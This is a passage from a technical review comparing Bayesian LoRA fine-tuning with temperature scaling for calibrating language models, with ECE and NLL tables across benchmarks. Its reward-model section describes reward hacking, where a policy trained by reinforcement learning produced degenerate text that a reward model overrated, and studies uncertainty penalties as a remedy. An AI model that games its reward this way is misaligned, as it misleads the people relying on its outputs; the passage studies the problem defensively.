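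Every Bayesian method reduced overconfidence on MMLU, usually by a lot. But there is no consistent sign that any of them lowered confidence on unfamiliar questions more than a fixed temperature would. Four of the nine figures are within about two points of the last column, three are lower by four to seven points, and two are higher by about eight. The calculation is crude, and the chemistry and physics sets have only about 100 questions each, so their accuracy figures have a standard error of about five points. A modest effect could therefore go undetected.

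IVON-LoRA is the best candidate for such an effect, with confidence seven points below the figure in the last column. But little of this difference comes from averaging over weights. With the mean weights alone, the inferred confidence already falls from 93% to 56%, whereas a single temperature would give 64%. When Cong and colleagues varied the width of the posterior at prediction time, from full width down to zero, the average ECE on MMLU stayed between 11.9% and 13.4%. Training with noisy weights seems to have made the model itself less confident on these questions.

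BLoB's mean weights alone also account for most of its reduction in ECE on MMLU, 81% with Llama-3.2-3B and 57% with Llama-2-7B.

The training-free method adds noise to a finished adapter, so any improvement has to come from the noise. On Llama-3.1-8B, Shi and colleagues found that the noise lowered the ECE of an ordinary adapter by only 2.6 points on OpenBookQA, but by 17.8 points on college chemistry, from 32.5% to 14.6%. A single temperature would probably have lowered the chemistry ECE by six or seven points. The larger gain on chemistry isn't good evidence that the noise matters more on unfamiliar questions, because it wasn't stable. For an adapter trained in almost the same way, with a little weight decay, the noise lowered the chemistry ECE by 7.6 points, about what a temperature would do. Even for the first adapter, the noise only lowered the chemistry NLL from 1.91 to 1.39, which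 is what a model would get by giving every answer equal probability.

*Bayesian-LoRA* used the same four exam subjects as Yang and colleagues and reported an ECE of 11.1% to 20.4%. Its inferred confidence fell from 87% on OpenBookQA to between 54% and 64% on the exam subjects. The NLL was below 1.39 on every subject except law, where it was 1.42. These are the best results on the four subjects among the adapter methods tested with Llama-2-7B, but they can't all be attributed to the posterior because the training also used label smoothing. The results also can't be compared with a fixed temperature, because the paper's point-estimate row combines one checkpoint for OpenBookQA with another for everything else.

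### Measures that can detect the difference

When a model starts out overconfident on unfamiliar questions, any reduction in confidence improves its ECE and NLL there. On Llama-3.2-3B, the diagonal Laplace approximation had the lowest average ECE on MMLU of all the methods that Cong and colleagues tested, 8.4%. On OpenBookQA its ECE was 17.1%, slightly worse than the point estimate's. It got nearly a fifth of those questions wrong, so an ECE of that size could mean an average confidence of about 98% or about 64%. Its NLL was only 0.61, which is too low for 98%, so it must have been underconfident. Its confidence was low on all the questions, and this happened to be appropriate for the hard ones.

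Ranking inputs by uncertainty is a better test, because a fixed temperature can't change the ranking by confidence when there are two options and usually changes it little when there are four. If uncertainty rises specifically on unfamiliar inputs, it should separate them from familiar ones with a high AUROC. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) turns the OpenBookQA test into a ranking test, with ARC as the small shift and law and medical questions as the large one. Its posteriors cover the routers that choose which parts of a model process each token, rather than adapters.

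A posterior also offers a score that a point estimate lacks. Let $p_s$ be the prediction of draw $s$, $\bar p$ the average over $S$ draws, and $H$ the entropy. The mutual information between the prediction and the weights is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} H(p_s)$$

$I$ is zero if every draw gives two answers 50% each. It is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if half the draws are certain of one answer and half of the other, even though the average is still 50% each. Mutual information therefore measures only the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between plausible adapters, which is the part that should grow on unfamiliar inputs.

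Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used it with Laplace posteriors on RoBERTa-large. They tested three sentiment classifiers, using news articles from AG News as the unfamiliar texts. With their method of setting the prior precision $\lambda$, the AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.81 at every training set size. For a news topic classifier, with film reviews as the unfamiliar texts, it was 0.83 to 0.90. So disagreement between adapters rises on unfamiliar text, although it ranked about one pair in five wrongly in the sentiment tests.

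The choice of $\lambda$ also affected AUROC here. On the sentiment tasks, the value that maximises the marginal likelihood gave a lower AUROC in all 34 runs, and the gap was widest with 64 training examples. On news topics, that value did badly with little data but gave the highest AUROC with 4,096 examples.

The experiment leaves out the point estimate because it has no posterior. But the point estimate's plain confidence could have served as a score and was the obvious baseline. Zhou and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 0.941 for confidence alone with the same encoder on text from other tasks. Their datasets were different, so this doesn't show that confidence would have outperformed the posterior, but without the comparison it is unclear whether the posterior added anything.

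*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) split uncertainty into disagreement between posterior draws and the average entropy of the individual draws. It trained adapters to judge whether sentences are grammatical and used film reviews and pairs of news sentences as unfamiliar text. Disagreement was clearly higher on the unfamiliar text, but average entropy differed more. This weakens the usual argument for a posterior, because entropy can also be computed from a single adapter. The paper attributes the improved detection to both Bayesian learning and the restriction of the adapters to a small subspace. As with BLoB and IVON-LoRA, Bayesian training may help mainly by producing better individual models.

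Another useful test is whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. *Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then switched from text of many genres to sentences based on image captions. After the switch, both ordinary LoRA and Laplace-LoRA were overconfident in answers given with 70% to 90% confidence. The confidence of the paper's own method, which uses a prior over matrices with perpendicular columns, stayed close to its accuracy. The method also separated right from wrong answers 5% to 7% better than a simpler Gaussian posterior. A uniform reduction in confidence could not explain this difference between posteriors. The shift is mild, however, since the task and the labels stay the same.

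### Reward models

Reward models provide an unusually clean test, because lowering every score by the same amount has no effect on the outcome. A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x, y)$ that should predict how much people like the response. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which one was preferred. The usual assumption is that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability

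$$\sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\bigr)$$

The simplest way to use the model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ responses and the one with the highest reward wins. As $n$ grows, the winner is more and more likely to be a response whose reward is too high by mistake. Such mistakes should be most common on text unlike the training pairs, so a strong search tends to find exactly the inputs on which the reward model is least reliable. A standard measure of the strength of the search is

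$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the winners from ordinary responses. It is 1.4 for 10 responses, 3.6 for 100 and 8.4 for 12,500.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model can overrate poor responses when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning to raise its reward. When asked for a company that gives back to the community, the language model eventually repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The reward model scored this response at 7.1, while a much larger reward model, which stood in for human judgement, scored it at −0.9.

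Their remedy applies Laplace-LoRA to the reward model after training. Each response then has a Gaussian reward, with the usual score as its mean and a variance $\Lambda(x, y)$. They subtract a penalty for uncertainty in one of two ways,

$$r - k\sqrt{\Lambda} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r - k\Lambda$$

where $k$ sets the strength. Suppose one response has a reward of 3 and a variance of 0.25, and another has a reward of 4 and a variance of 4. Without a penalty, the second wins. With $k = 1$, the first wins under both formulas, by 2.5 to 2 with the standard deviation and by 2.75 to 0 with the variance.

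Applying the same penalty to every response, or dividing all rewards by the same temperature, would not change which response has the highest reward. Any benefit must therefore come from differences in uncertainty between responses to the same prompt.

Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in place of human judges to label preferences between pairs of responses. They trained rank-8 adapters on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to predict these preferences. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model then generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

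With the ordinary reward model, the small model's score for the winners kept rising with $n$, while the large model's score for them eventually fell. The uncertainty penalty considerably reduced this problem. The penalty also grew as the search became stronger, as one would expect if the search was moving into unfamiliar text. An ensemble of separately trained reward models did much better than a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further.

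The variance and standard-deviation penalties performed similarly, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance. At the largest values of $k$, up to 30, the standard-deviation penalty lost more of its benefit. This may be because the training pairs constrain only differences between rewards. Adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no preference, so the posterior can be very uncertain about this shared part of the rewards. If the shared part is independent of the rest, it adds the same amount to every variance, which has no effect on the ranking under the variance penalty but shrinks the differences between standard deviations. For example, variances of 0.25 and 1 have standard deviations 0.5 apart, but adding a shared variance of 4 to both shrinks the gap to 0.17.

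The ensemble formula averages the members' rewards and combines their Laplace variances, but leaves out the disagreement between members. Three reward models that score a response at 1, 4 and 7 would incur the same penalty as three that all score it at 4, if both sets had the same Laplace variances.

These results are better evidence for a useful posterior than the exam questions are, because uncertainty can change which response wins only if it differs between responses. It is less clear that the uncertainty measures unfamiliarity, since it might partly track a simpler property, such as response length, and the experiment does not compare it with a length penalty. The paper claims in its conclusion that the method also achieves the highest reward in reinforcement learning, but it presents no results for this. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test because it can change the language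 model itself, while best-of-$n$ can only choose among responses the model would already write.

A posterior centred on one set of weights may also miss errors that all its draws share. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the search found outputs that every member of an ensemble of reward models scored too highly. They also cite a finding that ensembles of adapters did about as well as full ensembles in best-of-$n$, while ensembles of last layers helped little. The last-layer posterior similarly helped little on exam questions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) pursues the same goal with a different Bayesian reward model. The evidence for Laplace-LoRA itself still comes from a reward model with 70 million weights, a hundredth the size of the model whose output it was meant to predict.

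## Whether Bayesian fine-tuning beats temperature scaling

Overconfidence is simpler to correct in an overfitted classifier than in a reward model, whose uncertainty has to differ from one response to the next. The classifier is too confident about nearly everything, so dividing its logits by one number may be enough. A Bayesian method therefore has to beat a temperature-scaled point estimate, which is a much stronger baseline than an uncorrected one.

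### What one number can do

Temperature scaling adds almost no computation to a prediction and never changes the predicted class. The Bayesian alternatives are slower. *Bayesian-LoRA* reports that a Laplace approximation over the last layer takes 1.9 times as long as a model with an ordinary adapter, one over all the adapters takes 4.4 times as long, and BLoB with four draws takes 6.3 times as long.

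Choosing the temperature is easy too. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the NLL on held-out examples is a convex function of $1/T$, so an optimizer can't get stuck in a local minimum. If the classifier makes at least one mistake on those examples, there is exactly one best temperature, and at that temperature

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log p_T(y_i \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} H\bigl(p_T(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr)$$

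where $H$ is the entropy. The left side is the classifier's actual loss. The right side is the loss it would have on average if its own probabilities were correct.

By an older geometric result, of all predictions with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. So if we know only how uncertain a prediction should be, temperature scaling reaches that uncertainty with the smallest change to the prediction.

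### What one number cannot do

Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every input. Suppose a classifier has 90% confidence on every two-option question, but is right on 90% of one half and only 60% of the other. The best single temperature, $T = 2$, lowers every confidence to 75%. The ECE is then zero because 75% of all the answers are right, even though the confidence is 15 points too low for the first half and 15 points too high for the second. A method that gives 90% to the first half and 60% to the second also has zero ECE, but its NLL is 0.50, compared with 0.56 for temperature scaling.

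Temperature scaling also can't change how two-option questions rank by confidence. If $g$ is the gap between the two logits, the confidence is $\sigma(|g|/T)$, which rises with $|g|$ at any temperature. A question with a gap of 4 always gets higher confidence than one with a gap of 3, so the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones doesn't change. A posterior can reverse the order. If the gap of 4 has a variance of 16 and the gap of 3 has a variance of 1, the formula that Kristiadi and colleagues used shrinks them to 1.5 and 2.5.

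With more than two answer options, temperature can change how questions rank by confidence, though one can't plan for the change to be useful. Suppose one question's leading answer has a logit 1 above one rival and 13 above the other two, while another question's leading answer has a logit 2.2 above all three rivals. The confidences are 73% and 75% at $T = 1$, but 62% and 50% at $T = 2$, so the order reverses.

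Mattei and Loureiro mention extensions of temperature scaling in which a neural network computes a temperature for each input, and others that mix predictions made at several temperatures. Like ordinary temperature scaling, these need labels, but they have more parameters to fit.

### The same held-out labels for both methods

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison in their second experiment on Llama-2-7B. They held out a fifth of the training data to choose a checkpoint, and used the same data to tune either the temperature or Laplace-LoRA's prior precision $\lambda$. Both methods therefore used held-out labels to set the overall level of confidence, but only Laplace-LoRA could also vary the correction from question to question.

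The last column divides the reduction in NLL from temperature scaling by the reduction from Laplace-LoRA.

| Question set | ECE, point estimate | ECE, temperature | ECE, Laplace-LoRA | NLL, point estimate | NLL, temperature | NLL, Laplace-LoRA | Temperature's share of the NLL gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 30.8% | 12.8% | 7.8% | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 99% |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 95% |
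| ARC-Easy | 8.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 85% |
| Winogrande-medium | 24.9% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 98% |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 44% |
| BoolQ | 7.4% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 89% |

Laplace-LoRA had lower NLL than temperature scaling on all six datasets and lower ECE on five. But where the point estimate was very poor, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the excess loss just by dividing the logits by a constant. It can therefore provide most of the large improvement in the original Laplace-LoRA results.

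The shares overstate the difference between the methods on OpenBookQA. The total gain was only 0.09, and because the published figures are rounded, temperature scaling's share could be anywhere from 33% to 56%. The remaining difference of 0.05 is the largest in the table, and it corresponds to a rise in the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct answer from 51% to 54%.

The two methods were even closer on smaller text encoders. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large on six classification tasks each. Laplace-LoRA had the lower ECE in 10 of the 12 cases, by less than a percentage point on average. The NLLs never differed by more than 0.02 and were tied in five cases.

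### Why temperature scaling did badly on Winogrande-small

An ECE of 12.8% after temperature scaling is surprisingly high, because the method is meant to correct the average level of confidence. The equation above suggests an explanation, assuming that Yang and colleagues chose the temperature in the usual way, by minimising NLL. If the held-out NLL was close to the 0.68 on the test set, the average entropy was also about 0.68. A two-option prediction with that entropy has a confidence of only 58%, and because entropy is a concave function of confidence, the average confidence can't have been higher. Accuracy was 67%, so temperature scaling had apparently made the model *under*confident by at least nine points. If the model were overconfident instead, its average confidence would have to be about 80%, which would require a held-out NLL of 0.50 or less.

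The likely cause is the overfitted model's extremely confident mistakes. Each one adds so much to the NLL that the temperature that minimizes it is very high, which lowers confidence too much on the other examples. Mattei and Loureiro describe another method, expectation consistency, which sets the temperature so that average confidence matches accuracy on the held-out examples. This would probably have given a lower ECE and a slightly higher NLL. Part of Laplace-LoRA's lead in ECE on this dataset therefore comes from the usual practice of fitting the temperature to minimize NLL.

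Neither correction was much use on Winogrande-small, since both had a higher NLL than the 0.63 from giving every answer 67% confidence.

Temperature scaling's only win in ECE, on ARC-Challenge, could easily be chance, because the test set has only 299 questions. If a perfectly calibrated classifier's confidences were spread evenly over ten bins, with about 30 questions in each, random gaps between accuracy and confidence would still produce an ECE of roughly 6%. With ten times as many questions, its ECE would be about 2%. Averaging over three training runs doesn't remove this error, because ECE averages the absolute sizes of the gaps. Neither 4.6% nor 7.5% is therefore clearly different from perfect calibration on a test this small.

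### Using the labels for training instead

Laplace-LoRA can train on every example when it sets $\lambda$ using the marginal likelihood. Someone with a fixed number of labels would want to compare this version with temperature scaling applied to a model trained on four fifths of the data.

Averaged over the six question sets in the two sets of published results, both approaches had an NLL of 0.60. Laplace-LoRA without held-out labels had an ECE of 5.1%, against 6.4% for temperature scaling, and an accuracy of 76.0%, against 75.7%. The runs also stopped at different points (one after a fixed 5,000 steps, the other at the best held-out accuracy), so this is a rough comparison and not a controlled experiment. Still, it suggests that setting some labels aside makes results only slightly worse.

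Laplace-LoRA had its biggest advantage on Winogrande-small, with an NLL of 0.60 against 0.68. Temperature scaling had only 128 held-out examples there. Mattei and Loureiro show that the curvature of the held-out loss equals the average variance of the logits under the model's own predictions, which can be used to estimate how precisely a set of a given size determines the temperature. Suppose that after temperature scaling, the two logits for every two-option question differ by 1, which gives 73% confidence. The standard error of $1/T$ is then about 20% with 128 examples and 7% with 991, a fifth of OpenBookQA's training set. An error of 20% changes the confidence by about four percentage points.

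A small held-out set is also a problem for very accurate models, because the best temperature is zero if the set contains no mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B answered 95.6% of ARC-Easy questions correctly after fine-tuning, so a random set of 50 would contain no mistakes about one time in ten. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can't raise confidence, or adding a little regularisation.

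### New subjects

Yang and colleagues also applied the temperature and $\lambda$ chosen on OpenBookQA to questions from other sources. The table includes a last-layer Laplace approximation, with its own $\lambda$ chosen on the same held-out labels.

| Questions | ECE, point estimate | ECE, temperature | ECE, all adapters | ECE, last layer | NLL, point estimate | NLL, temperature | NLL, all adapters | NLL, last layer |
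|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 12.2% | 9.4% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.6% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 4.9% | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Computer science | 22.0% | 16.4% | 14.5% | 12.6% | 1.40 | 1.31 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| Engineering | 20.7% | 16.1% | 12.8% | 12.6% | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Law | 28.4% | 22.7% | 23.9% | 15.7% | 1.81 | 1.65 | 1.68 | 1.49 |
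| Health | 23.2% | 17.4% | 17.6% | 15.3% | 1.48 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.31 |

On the ARC questions, which resemble OpenBookQA, the full posterior did better than temperature scaling. On the four exam subjects, the two were about equal. Their ECEs differed by at most 3.3 points, which is less than the standard deviation of temperature scaling's ECE between training runs (4.6 to 6.0 points).

Adding the ECE to the accuracy, as before, gives an average confidence of about 61% on the exam subjects for both methods. The earlier estimates of a single temperature's effect on unfamiliar questions were crude, but an actual temperature produced the same result here. If the full posterior responded to how unfamiliar the exam subjects are, its confidence should have been clearly lower.

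The last-layer posterior had lower confidence, about 57%, and the lowest ECE on all four subjects. It had barely helped on the same subjects when $\lambda$ was set by the marginal likelihood, but tuning $\lambda$ on held-out labels made the posterior much wider. Still, the last-layer posterior isn't a dependable choice. On RoBERTa-large, with the same kind of tuning, its ECE on the word-meaning task WiC was 13.1%, compared with 6.4% for temperature scaling and 4.7% for the full posterior.

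These figures also reverse the ECE comparison with *Bayesian-LoRA*, which averaged 15.2% on the four exam subjects, against 14.1% for the tuned last-layer posterior from 2023. The table in *Bayesian-LoRA* shows a much higher ECE for the last-layer method because it takes those entries from the checkpoint without held-out tuning. *Bayesian-LoRA* still had the better average NLL, 1.28 against 1.34.

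Choosing a better checkpoint helped more than temperature scaling and about as much as Laplace-LoRA. On the exam subjects, the point estimate at 5,000 steps had an average ECE of 35.5% and an average NLL of 2.08. Applying Laplace-LoRA to that model reduced these to 21.0% and 1.54. The checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy had an ECE of 23.6% and an NLL of 1.53 without any correction.

### New formats

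The temperature fitted on OpenBookQA lowered calibration error on every new subject, but all the questions were multiple choice. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change. They measured the calibration of four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and a medical exam collection. The models had already gone through preference training, which tends to make models overconfident. The data for training and calibration came from similar questions in one test and from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with written answers, in the other.

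The table shows the ECE on the multiple-choice questions. The last column is for a trained alternative, CALM.

| Model | No correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM trained on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8% | 2.2% | 25.1% | 10.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8% | 2.9% | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| OLMo 2-7B | 11.2% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 27.4% | 8.2% |
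| Average | 17.1% | 4.2% | 17.0% | 7.8% |

Temperature scaling removed three quarters of the calibration error when the temperature was fitted on similar questions. When it was fitted on Alpaca, the error did not fall on average, and two of the four models became worse calibrated. This may be because a temperature fitted on written answers reflects confidence about ordinary words, which may have little to do with confidence about a choice between four letters. A temperature can apparently carry over to a new subject in a familiar format, but it will probably need refitting if the format changes.

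### Temperatures learned during training

CALM, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, trains the model and a set of temperatures together, in the hope of making the model's confidence less dependent on the dataset. Instead of one temperature it has a temperature $\tau_y$ and a shift $l_y$ for every token $y$ in the vocabulary:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{z_y}{\tau_y} + l_y\right)$$

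CALM solves two nested problems during training. The inner problem is to find model weights that minimise the usual loss, given the current temperatures and shifts. The outer problem is to find temperatures and shifts that make predictions on held-out inputs as uncertain as possible, which requires no labels. An exact solution would need second derivatives of the loss for billions of weights, so CALM instead takes a few trial gradient steps on the inner problem and penalises the weights according to how much those steps reduce the loss.

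Maximum entropy is a strange goal for calibration because it has no connection with accuracy. The method relies on the models already being overconfident, so that adding uncertainty helps, and on the inner problem to keep the uncertainty from going too far. The table shows that this worked fairly well on Alpaca. When similar questions were available, ordinary temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CALM on all four models.

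CALM also lacks the guarantee that predictions stay the same. With separate temperatures of 2 and 1, for example, logits of 4 and 3 become 2 and 3, so the second answer becomes the prediction. CALM changes the model's weights as well. After training on Alpaca, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and Llama-3.1-Tulu's average on five other benchmarks fell from 72.8% to 67.0%.

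The separate temperatures seem essential. A version of CALM with a single learned temperature left Mistral-7B with an ECE of 31.4%, worse than the 27.4% from ordinary temperature scaling on Alpaca. The experiments don't include a Bayesian method, so they don't show whether a posterior over adapters would have given better calibration after the change of format.

### Mathematics with larger models

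The comparisons most favourable to Bayesian methods come from *Bayesian-LoRA*, which fine-tuned two larger models on competition problems from the MATH dataset. The models write out their reasoning, and both uncertainty measures apply to the written solution.

| Model | Method | NLL | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Point estimate | 2.17 | 12.2% | 49.8% |
| | Temperature | 1.96 | 10.7% | 49.9% |
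| | Laplace-LoRA | 0.81 | 7.1% | 49.8% |
| | BLoB, ten draws | 1.21 | 8.4% | 47.2% |
| | *Bayesian-LoRA*, four draws | 0.51 | 5.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Point estimate | 1.10 | 9.0% | 61.8% |
| | Temperature | 1.02 | 8.9% | 61.7% |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 0.90 | 7.1% | 61.8% |
| | BLoB, ten draws | 0.99 | 7.2% | 60.4% |
| | *Bayesian-LoRA*, four draws | 0.72 | 6.3% | 61.9% |

Here temperature scaling reduced NLL only 15% as much as Laplace-LoRA did on the smaller model and 39% as much on the larger one. At face value, this reverses the result on short answers.

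The temperature baseline is questionable. The paper doesn't report how the temperature was chosen. On ordinary text from WikiText-2, temperature scaling raised the NLL from 1.76 to 1.78 on the validation set and from 1.75 to 1.77 on the test set. A temperature chosen to minimise validation NLL can't raise it, because $T = 1$, which leaves the logits unchanged, is always an option. So that temperature must have come from other data or another criterion, and the MATH results may have the same weakness. The small changes in accuracy are also puzzling, because the evaluation always picks the most probable next token, and temperature can't change which token that is.

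The point estimate itself looks odd. If the NLL is averaged per token, 2.17 means the model gave a typical token in the solutions a probability of about 11%, which is very low for a model that solves half the problems.

Long answers complicate temperature scaling. For a single choice, a higher temperature always means more uncertainty. In text generation, the temperature applies to each token separately, and Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token example in which raising it can reduce the overall uncertainty. The first token is almost a coin toss. After one outcome the second token is nearly certain, and after the other it is almost a coin toss again. At a very low temperature, the model favours the outcome that leads to the second toss. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 weakens this preference and lowers the entropy of the pair from 1.077 to 1.053. The effect is small and the example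 artificial, but it shows that raising the temperature isn't guaranteed to increase the uncertainty of a long answer.

### Differences in tuning

Tuning the learning rate and weight decay can matter more than choosing between a Bayesian posterior and temperature scaling. In an appendix, *Bayesian-LoRA* tunes both settings for its own method on Llama-2-7B. On Winogrande-small, this lowered the NLL from 0.79 to 0.55, a drop twelve times as large as Laplace-LoRA's lead of 0.02 over temperature scaling on the same dataset. On Winogrande-medium, it lowered the NLL from 0.62 to 0.53 but raised the ECE from 3.0% to 7.9%, so even for a single method, whether tuning helps can depend on the measure.

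The training recipes also differ. *Bayesian-LoRA* uses label smoothing, but its temperature-scaling results on Llama-2-7B come from Yang and colleagues, who trained without it. When Jin and colleagues trained their four models on similar questions with label smoothing but no posterior, the ECE was between 5.0% and 6.5% on three of them and 19.0% on Mistral-7B. *Bayesian-LoRA* had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on four of the six question sets and a lower NLL on four, but a fair test would train the point estimate with the same label smoothing before fitting its temperature.

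The methods also differ in how much computation they use. With enough computation for four to ten passes per question, one could also average several separately trained adapters and then apply a temperature. The comparisons above do not include that baseline.

### Using both

Nothing forces a choice between the two methods. A temperature doesn't need logits, because Mattei and Loureiro show that it works equally well on probabilities:

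$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

One can therefore average a posterior's predictions and then apply a temperature to the result. This would be most useful where a posterior overcorrects, as Laplace-LoRA did with Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Easy. If every four-option prediction had a confidence of 62%, with the rest shared equally, a temperature of about 0.4 would raise it to 95%, close to that model's accuracy. In this simple case, the temperature would preserve the posterior's ordering of questions by confidence, and held-out labels would determine the overall level of confidence.

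Bayesian inference can also be used on the temperature itself. Mattei and Loureiro cite a 2024 method for language models that uses variational inference to fit the temperature. This takes far less compute than fitting a posterior over millions of adapter weights.

A posterior could improve on a well-chosen temperature by ranking the answers better by confidence. Suppose a company wants a person to check the least certain tenth of its model's yes-or-no answers. Changing the temperature would not change which answers are checked, but using a posterior might. Laplace-LoRA's small leads in NLL on the two-option question sets, between 0.01 and 0.03, hint that its ranking is slightly better. None of these comparisons includes a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which would test this directly.
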